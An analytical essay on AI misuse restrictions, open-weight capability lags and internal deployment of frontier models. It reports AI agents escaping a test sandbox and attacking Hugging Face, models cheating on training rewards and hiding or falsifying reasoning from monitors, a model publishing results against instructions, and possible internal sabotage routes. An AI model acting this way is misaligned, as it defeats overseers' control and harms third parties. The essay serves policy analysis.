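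The strength of the objection depends on what the developer withholds. If criminals can already get an exploit for a published flaw from a downloaded model, refusing to write one for a vetted researcher protects nobody and slows her down. Blue's limits on the newest general models are hard to defend for this kind of work. The case for restricting GPT-6 Cyber is much stronger. That model found 81 serious flaws in a browser that earlier leading models had already searched, and a criminal with a weaker open-weight model would probably have missed most of them.

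## What a restriction prevents, what it costs and how long it lasts

OpenAI's limits on Blue customers are an example of the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" described in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023). Nearly every measure against harmful uses of AI also hinders good uses, so a restriction makes sense only when the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it blocks.

### When to restrict an ability

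Misuse happens in stages. Someone gets the ability to do harm and uses it, and the harm spreads until other people contain it or punish the culprit. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes an email tailored to an employee to trick them into giving away a password. An AI developer can try to stop its model from writing such emails, the employer can filter them out, and the police can arrest the sender.

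Anderljung and Hazell prefer the later measures where they work, because the people who take them know more about the situation. The employer's filter can check whether the sender's address imitates a colleague's, but the developer sees only a friendly message that could also be marketing, so it would have to block many honest customers to stop a few criminals.

They think a developer has better reason to restrict an AI's abilities when the possible harm is very large, when later measures work badly, or when the restriction barely affects honest users. All three conditions apply to programs that can design poisons. In 2021, two researchers changed a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Emergency services can do little once someone has released a nerve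 agent. If such a program ran only on its developer's servers, a filter could hide the most toxic molecules from everyone except approved researchers.

Biological weapons fit these conditions about as well as poisons do. Hacking fits them less well, because companies can repair flaws, remove intruders and restore lost data, and because much of the skill a criminal wants is part of ordinary programming.

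Anderljung and Hazell compare restrictions by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from honest use. The Targetedness Ratio, in their equation, is the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on honest use. A restriction does more good than harm if the product is above 1. For example, if the harm is a tenth of the benefit, and a restriction removes 60% of the harm and 5% of the benefit, the product is 0.1 × (60 ÷ 5), or 1.2.

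### The net gain from a restriction

These ratios show whether a restriction is worthwhile, but not how much it is worth over the time it lasts. A simple formula adds time to the same idea:

net gain = *T* × [*h*(1 − *s*) − *u* · *r*]

Here *T* is the number of months until anyone can download an equally capable model, and *h* is the monthly harm if the developer sells the ability openly. The share of misusers who get the ability despite the restriction, through a jailbreak or from another model, is *s*. The ability is worth *u* a month to honest users, and they lose a share *r* of that value under the restriction.

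Suppose *h* is $100 million a month, *u* is $1 billion a month, 40% of misusers get the ability anyway, and honest users lose 5% of its value. The restriction then prevents $60 million of harm a month and costs honest users $50 million, for a net gain of $10 million a month. If an equally capable model takes four months to arrive, the total gain is $40 million. If honest users lose 7% instead, their loss is $70 million a month, and the restriction causes a net loss of $40 million over the four months.

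| Share of value that honest users lose | Two months | Four months | Eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | gain of 20 | gain of 40 | gain of 80 |
| 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7% | loss of 20 | loss of 40 | loss of 80 |

The lag therefore determines how much a restriction gains or loses, but not whether it does more good than harm. A developer can't justify a badly aimed restriction by saying that its rivals are far behind, because a longer lag makes the loss bigger. A short lag leaves less to gain from a well-aimed restriction, but isn't by itself a reason to drop it.

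The same formula applies to every option. With a filter, successful jailbreakers count towards *s* and false positives towards *r*. With vetted access, *s* includes people who steal an account, and *r* includes honest applicants the developer turns down. Weaker training may also deprive customers of related skills, which raises *r*. If the developer withholds the ability from everyone, *r* is 1. In this example, withholding it would be worthwhile only if open sale caused more than about $1.7 billion of harm a month.

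These results assume that nothing changes during the delay, but open-weight models improve gradually. Suppose *s* rises steadily from 40% to 100% over the four months. If honest users' loss stays at 5%, the restriction stops being worthwhile once *s* reaches 50%, after about 20 days. But honest users can download the improving models too, so their loss should shrink, and the restriction would be worth keeping for longer. A developer should therefore recalculate during the delay instead of waiting until the open models have fully caught up.

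### Catastrophes and repairs

The monthly harm *h* is easiest to estimate for frequent crimes such as fraud. Rare catastrophes hardly show up in past records. Suppose open sale adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of an attack that costs $1 trillion. That averages $100 million a month, as much as all the ordinary harm in the example. But there is a 99.5% chance that no such attack would happen in four years, so someone who estimated *h* from those years would almost certainly leave out this harm.

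Including it can reverse the result. If the restriction keeps the ability from 60% of the people who might attempt such an attack, it prevents another $60 million of harm a month on average. The restriction that cost honest users 7% then goes from losing $10 million a month to gaining $50 million a month, or $200 million over four months.

The formula also leaves out the lasting benefit of repairs. If defenders use the four months to fix flaws, and this cuts later harm by $5 million a month for two years, the delay is worth another $120 million. That would turn the $40 million loss into an $80 million gain. Whether the restriction produces a net gain can then depend on how long the delay lasts. If the fixes take three months to reach users and an equally capable model becomes available after two, much of that benefit is lost.

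### How soon an equal model is free to download

For models in general, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of about three months. The gap in ability is similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

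The lag seems to be somewhat longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to complete a long attack from start to finish. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

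AISI warned that its estimate might not hold after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in ability in April. A later estimate from Epoch AI is consistent with that warning. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skill, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, a company, estimates a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The tests differ too much to show whether the lag has grown since July, but all three estimates fall between four and seven months.

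The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers can tune models to them, deliberately or not. But according to the post, the private tests could overstate the gap if testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that make them perform worse.

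An open-weight model can also catch up on some tasks long before others. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the newest closed models. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier, had reached only step 11.

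Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern on CyScenarioBench, the security company's test of long attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could complete any of its tasks. Closed models first did so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 a few months later. Irregular thinks open-weight models now lack reliability over long operations more than basic hacking knowledge.

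The lag also depends on what the developers of open-weight models decide to release. In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch was counting it as an open-weight model. Even a short delay like this gives defenders more time.

A restriction may end well before an open-weight model catches up. In the earlier comparison of release dates, Anthropic and OpenAI had a comparable model on general sale within about two months. Filters on that model can preserve some of the protection. But if competition leads a developer to drop a restriction after two months, an open-weight lag of four to seven months overstates how long the restriction lasts.

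### What attackers can already use

Nobody knows what share of misusers can get a dangerous ability elsewhere, but real attacks provide some evidence. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This shows that the attackers could assemble an agent without buying a finished one. It doesn't prove that they used an open-weight model, because an open-source agent can call a closed one.

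Most of the evidence concerns what freely available models can do. In November, the testing company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that a version of GPT-6 Sol available only through OpenAI's Daybreak programme achieved about 81% of the goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, which required using one company's network to get into another's. GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 goals there and DeepSeek met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

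In another test that month, the Israeli company A Security built several web applications and planted 14 flaws in each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models tested. But those closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI and did not include Claude Mythos. A Security's own software also divided up the work, which would help a model that is weak at planning.

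Open-weight models are also good at exploiting flaws that others have already found. Firefox's programmers publish their fixes before the updated browser reaches users, so an attacker can read a fix and work out what was wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Refusals are a weak obstacle, since AISI's testers could ask again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and they did.

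So *s* is probably already high for known flaws and poorly defended companies. UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it had access to their networks. *s* should be much lower for new flaws in well-tested software, as GPT-6 Cyber's results with Firefox suggest. In the worked example, the restriction that costs honest users 5% is worthwhile only while *s* is below 50%. That may be true of finding new flaws but not of writing exploits for old ones.

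None of these figures apply to biology. AISI tested only hacking and cautions against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities.

### How much the models help with harm

The best direct test in biology is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials they needed.

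The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With only nine successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

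By other measures, the models seem to have helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across four of the tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

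The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence that a 2026 model would help a novice just as little. An agent that analyses DNA sequences with proper software might avoid some of these errors. Since the participants were novices, the trial also does not show how much AI would help a trained team.

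A small effect could still matter if the possible harm is large enough. The pooled estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of completing all three central tasks by 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Suppose that, without AI, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a biological attack that does $1 trillion of harm. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.32 too, it would add about $32 million of expected harm a month. The upper end of the range would add $135 million, while the lower end would mean that AI reduced the expected harm. The trial therefore can't show whether *h* is big enough to justify a strict filter, even for the models it tested.

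For hacking, researchers can observe real attacks, but it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious software flaws that came to light in October 2026, which people began calling "Black October". Lambert sees it as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise, but he also suggests that the strain on security teams may mean the system is working, as more people and money go into repairs. The number of reported flaws is a poor measure of *h*, because it rises when defenders do their job well.

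Lambert mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the same month. He warns against reading much into it, because thieves robbed cryptocurrency companies long before AI could help them. To estimate *h*, investigators would have to know which attacks would have failed or never started without the model.

### What honest customers lose

Revenue gives a rough lower limit for *u*, since customers presumably value a model at at least what they pay for it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $5.6 billion a month. At launch, Fable 5's filters were expected to interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. If customers lose a fifth of the value of those sessions by getting a weaker answer, *r* is 1% and the loss is about $56 million a month. If 40% of misusers get the ability anyway, the filters are worthwhile only if open sale would do at least $93 million of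 harm a month.

This estimate of the loss could be too high or too low. Fable brings in only part of Anthropic's revenue, which makes the estimate too high. But the estimate also leaves out the value many customers get from the model beyond its price, and it leaves out some people who never subscribe because the filters would always block their work.

A customer who switches models because of a restriction loses only the difference between the two models, while the developer loses the whole sale. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. Revolut switched to save money, but a customer annoyed by a filter can make the same switch.

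A developer may therefore reject a restriction that would benefit society. In the first example, the restriction prevents $60 million of harm a month and costs honest users $50 million, so society gains $10 million. Suppose the developer collects half of what the ability is worth to customers and would bear a tenth of the harm. The restriction would then cost the developer $25 million a month in sales and save it $6 million.

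### Whether delay is worth having

The security expert Bruce Schneier expects little from restrictions because of the high values of *s*. He argues that banning one model at best delays the problem briefly, in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, published on Schneier on Security after the US government's order against Fable 5 in June. He assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open ones less than a year. People can also close part of the gap with a better harness, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. Schneier cites a company in Prague that reproduced some of Anthropic's hacking results with a much smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness.

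He accepts that a delay might be useful if people used it to agree on what to do about AI in general. But he sees no institution that could bring about such an agreement, and the American government doesn't want to regulate the companies effectively.

Part of Schneier's account weakens his own argument. He thinks Fable's main advance was that it needs much less expertise from its user, because it pursues a difficult goal without a sophisticated harness or detailed instructions. If he's right, restricting Fable still stops people who couldn't have built the harness themselves. Anderljung and Hazell similarly argue, in the case of poisons, that it is worth reducing the number of people who can do harm even if some get around the restriction. Restricting Fable becomes less useful once someone publishes a good harness that anyone can download.

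Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, also expect access controls to fail once models are widely available, but they have a more definite plan for the time before then. They argue that attackers used to reserve tailored attacks for valuable targets because skilled labour was scarce. An agent can attack thousands of smaller targets, and the attacks can be profitable even if most fail. At $3 an attempt, the upper end of what DeepSeek cost in the Vals test, a criminal who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts makes money if each success brings in more than $3,000.

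Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents that can attack, to find the flaws criminals will exploit. Developers would keep these agents inside audited practice networks and use the findings to train other agents that can only defend. Someone could still steal an attacking agent, so the plan relies on access controls, which the researchers otherwise distrust. But a few audited sites are easier to guard than a product with millions of users, and the controls have to last only until defenders have used the findings.

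Hugging Face's experience supports their concern about unequipped defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defense. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face did this because it couldn't access sufficiently capable leading models. If he is right, restrictions meant to protect companies from hackers kept Hugging Face from using the best tools during an attack.

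Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release also quoted there, calls this overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. He thinks developers should not openly release the weights of models with dangerous abilities, which would lengthen *T* and give slow defenders more time.

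Schneier thinks a stopgap is worth having only if someone has a plan for the time it provides. Zhuo and colleagues think defenders must also get the restricted ability during that time. Vetted access can meet both conditions, but a ban on all access meets neither. Anderljung and Hazell's argument is more favourable to restrictions. By their reasoning, a restriction can be worthwhile without any repairs if it stops enough attackers and does little harm to honest users.

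Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a study of 13 large American companies that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not join. The gain was only about 40% when the comparison was with 26 large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the participants, so they may have been about to improve anyway. After a flaw is disclosed, someone still has to write the repair and every user has to install it. Two months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital with old equipment is likely to need much longer.

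A software update can't protect people from a new biological weapon, so the time gained by restricting a model has to be used to build other defences. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies that make chemicals to order should screen those orders and report suspicious ones to the police. For poisons, they think measures like this probably matter more than limits on AI. These measures also keep working after an equally capable model becomes free to download, because an attacker would still have to get the materials.

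## Keeping the strongest model inside and selling what it produces

A developer can let only its own staff use its strongest model and sell customers the results, rather than give outsiders some form of the model and rely on filters, vetting or weaker training. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house and offer customers narrower products for business, science and mathematics.

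### From using an agent to buying its results

Suppose a drug company wants a molecule that blocks a particular protein. If it licenses an agent, it can connect the agent to its own databases and direct the search as it likes, but it doesn't get the information inside the agent. If the developer keeps the model in-house, the drug company describes the problem, and the developer's staff run the agent, check its work and send back a list of candidate molecules.

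Keeping the model inside makes several kinds of misuse impossible or much harder. Customers can't jailbreak a model that never receives their messages, and they can't disguise a forbidden task as hundreds of harmless requests. Someone who steals a customer's account gets finished reports at most. A rival can't collect the model's answers in bulk to train its own. The developer's staff can also take a week to judge what a customer wants, while a filter would have to approve or reject the order in seconds.

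Results can be dangerous even when only the developer runs the agent. A thief could use a list of security flaws in a popular program, for example, and a buyer can lie about why they want it. The developer can close a customer's account but can't take back a report the customer has copied.

A narrow product prevents misuse only if it limits what customers can ask for. Customers can use a service that takes a protein's sequence and returns its shape for little else, but an "assistant for scientists" that accepts any question needs nearly the same filters as a general chatbot.

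Mathematics suits the sale of results because a buyer can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can verify. The manuscripts were free, so they are evidence that a company can share results without sharing access, but not that customers would pay for them. Some mathematical claims are also hard to settle. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still debating what he had achieved, according to *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026). Business advice is even harder to check, and a customer who can't question the model has to trust the developer's staff.

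### What Axios reported and what is on record

More than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources described models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that get better at cheating to earn rewards in training. Some of these models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

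Neither company confirmed this description of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company announced that it would keep future models for internal use. "Many employees" could mean a small share of the staff or most of them.

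Other evidence supports parts of the account. METR, which had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, found three internal models better than any the public had seen, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) had already acknowledged that earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively concealed what they were doing in rare cases. That behavior is much milder than what Mills's sources describe, but it came from an older model.

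David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, criticised the industry under his own name when he resigned. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him saying the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His concerns were mostly about workplace culture and ordinary harms, so they support the complaint about carelessness more than the claim that nobody can control the models.

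The companies have published some requirements of their own. On 18 November OpenAI described temporary pauses in training and said it had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its internal safety standards. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI also introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs its models run inside the company and lets staff stop dangerous ones. If customers can't use the strongest model, a system like this replaces customer filters as the main safeguard.

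Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August it said that it had not reached the threshold. METR's best estimate in November was a speed-up of about two times, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic may have crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied by promising a separate analysis and new safety and security measures. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and Nathan Calvin complains, in remarks reproduced by Mowshowitz, that it contains no binding rules on internal deployment.

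### The attack on Hugging Face

The main objection to this option comes from Anthropic itself, which warned Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Four months before that warning, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into a Hugging Face database, as Transformer describes in *Internal AI deployments have people worried*. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. The public had no access to either version, so checks on customers could not have prevented the attack.

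The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas early accounts had emphasised that Hugging Face held the answers to the test. OpenAI published its own technical report, also on 26 August. By then it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release.

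Security specialists mostly blame poor precautions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, partly agrees, arguing that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is evidence against OpenAI's precautions in July rather than against internal deployment in general. But the essay argues that controlling more capable agents will require much more research. It also argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

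A company can isolate a model more tightly when no customer depends on it. But its staff still want the model to do useful work, which gives it access to valuable systems. Before any customer used Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff used it for programming, producing data and other jobs it carried out alone. According to Anthropic, the model could not manage access permissions but still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about.

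Anthropic's assessment lists six ways Mythos Preview could do serious harm from inside the company, including deliberately doing safety research badly, hiding a weakness in the company's code, and tampering with its successor's training data. In each case, the model would have to attempt the action and get past the company's monitoring and security. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This estimate covers only internal use because the model was not on general sale. Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security, and wrote that its standard of care would not be good enough for much more capable models.

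An employee could also misuse an internal model. Transformer notes that researchers often work with versions that have no safeguards, and a malicious insider could use one to plan a cyberattack or help a foreign government steal the weights. Internal deployment means that only the company's staff and anyone who breaks in could misuse the model, rather than millions of people, but they may have access to a more dangerous version.

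Keeping a model internal lets a developer withdraw it without breaking a contract. Another unreleased OpenAI model posted its test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, despite instructions to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and then let staff use it again. But it did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident.

The law requires little more. Only one of three state AI safety laws, California's SB 53, was in force as of July. It requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and the largest must send regular reports to a state office. The reports are not public, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety measures they describe. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, thinks even the attack on Hugging Face would not have met any of the three laws' definitions of a reportable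 incident.

### Pachocki's common limits

Rules about sales can't prevent harm that a model does before it is sold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits for development as well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes a first limit that no developer would cross until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. He also wants companies to have examined the safety case for a new model by the time anyone first uses it. Both requirements would apply even if a company kept the model inside.

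Pachocki would base the limit partly on log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining. The model reads text in tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
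|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further major abilities, not yet known |

The percentages assume natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure. Small changes in the score have come with large changes in ability, but nobody could have predicted from the scores alone which abilities would appear. Pachocki does not propose an exact number for the first limit.

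Scores from different companies are hard to compare. David Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum of −ln *p* is 100 for both. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, they score 0.77 and 0.56 per token. The second model would seem much closer to the limit, or past it. Companies could divide by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to test their models on the same text.

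The measure also doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its agents stronger. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and says the limits should also use other measurements. For agents, those measurements would have to include tests of what the finished system can do.

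With a common limit, a company could stop at the limit without losing its place to a rival that carried on. So far the industry has no binding agreement on one. Sam Altman supports the idea, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific one.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Critics of internal deployment also worry that the public will know less and less about what AI can do. Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (2026) uses a chart of public and internal models from METR's report on Anthropic to compare the best model most employees could use with the best one available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 points on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Other methods gave 4.5 and 5.4 points;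 the larger figure accounts for the period when Fable was offline.

Five points is more than three times the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its own index since September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point gain takes a little over four months, or a little over two if Anthropic now improves 1.9 times as fast. This is a rough check because it assumes that a point means the same on both indexes. Anthropic's release dates fit the range reasonably well. The company was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally in late February, and Fable 5 went on general sale about three and a half months later.

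A lead of 5 points may matter less in practice than it seems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research, where tasks are messier and success is harder to define. By contrast, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as working without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews. Anthropic's models are also improving only about twice as fast as before, so much of the gain that employees feel evidently doesn't reach the finished model.

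An average over seven months doesn't show whether the gap is growing. Patel expects it to grow, because the same delay hides more progress when progress is faster. A three-month delay makes a gap of 3.5 points if models improve by 14 points a year, and about 6.7 points if they improve 1.9 times as fast. He also expects delays to get longer. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and train the model for tasks such as designing presentations, which its own AI research doesn't require. If each new model also threatens more people's jobs, releasing it may provoke a political reaction that quiet internal use would avoid.

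METR's chart shows the underlying pace of progress increasing once internal models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not changed. Outsiders know about the internal results because Anthropic invited METR in, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the cuts leave readers having to trust METR's judgement.

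A company can disclose its progress without releasing a model. OpenAI's perplexity chart includes a model that it has not put on sale, and regular disclosures like this would address much of the worry about secrecy. They would do far less to limit the concentration of power. Two competing drug companies can now rent the same agent. If the developer keeps the agent internal, it decides which company gets a result first, or develops the drug itself. In the formula from the previous section, honest users' loss *r* falls below 1 only for the work that the developer chooses to do for them.

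### Using only released models for AI research

Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. He thinks this would reveal progress sooner and ease the race between companies without reducing their revenue much. He doesn't claim it would slow development enough by itself.

The rule's effect would depend heavily on what a company must do before it releases a model. Suppose the company needs three months to build good filters, and the new model would make its research 20% faster. By waiting for release, the company would lose about 18 days of progress. If the model would double the speed of research, the company would lose three months. It would therefore be most tempted to release a model with unfinished filters when that model was most powerful. The rule would mainly delay internal use if an outside body had to approve the filters first, but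 it could mainly hasten release if no such approval were needed.

Two similar proposals create different incentives. Dario Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first.

| Rule | When the company may use a new model to build its successor | Research time gained by releasing a day earlier |
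|---|---|---|
| None | as soon as the model is ready | none |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days after training | none |
| Brinton's proposal | once the public can use it | one day |
| Patel's proposal | after 90 days of public use | one day |

Amodei's version gives a company no reason to rush the public release. It also does nothing to close the gap, since the company could wait 90 days and never release the model.

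Patel's version would at least expose the model to millions of people before the company relied on it. He accepts that the public model might refuse advanced AI research, so that rivals couldn't use it for that during the wait. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its research as long as Fable was on sale. But the public would then be testing a filtered model on other work, which would reveal little about how the unfiltered one behaves when it helps build its successor. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, Adam Yedidia (2026) finds the proposal convincing overall but doubts that a period of public use without incidents is strong evidence of safety. Anthropic gives a reason for that doubt in its April assessment, where it accepts that a model could in principle hide bad intentions for many months after release, though it considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6.

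Any such rule also needs an exception for safety tests, because a company has to run a model before it can decide whether to release it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so Brinton's rule would not have prevented the attack.

His rule would still allow a company to keep a model in-house and sell its results, as long as it didn't also use the model to develop AI. The company could then profit from internal deployment without using it in the race to build a successor. The rule would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to tell whether an agent that improved a piece of software was working for a customer or for the company's researchers.

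### Whether the results could pay for the model

A company that keeps its strongest model inside can still sell weaker ones. Its losses depend on how those compare with other companies' products. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a company that released nothing new would soon be charging for models no better than ones customers could download. It has to keep improving the models it sells, even if they always stay behind the internal one.

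Selling results could bring in some of the revenue lost by keeping the model inside. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. At $40 per million tokens, the list price of the strongest models on general sale, those tokens would sell for $1,240. Suppose that one run in five produces a result worth selling, and that for each such result experts spend 50 hours, at $100 an hour, preparing the problem and checking the answer. Each result then costs $11,200, including the sales the company gives up by using its chips for these runs. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million tokens, the cost rises to about $24,400.

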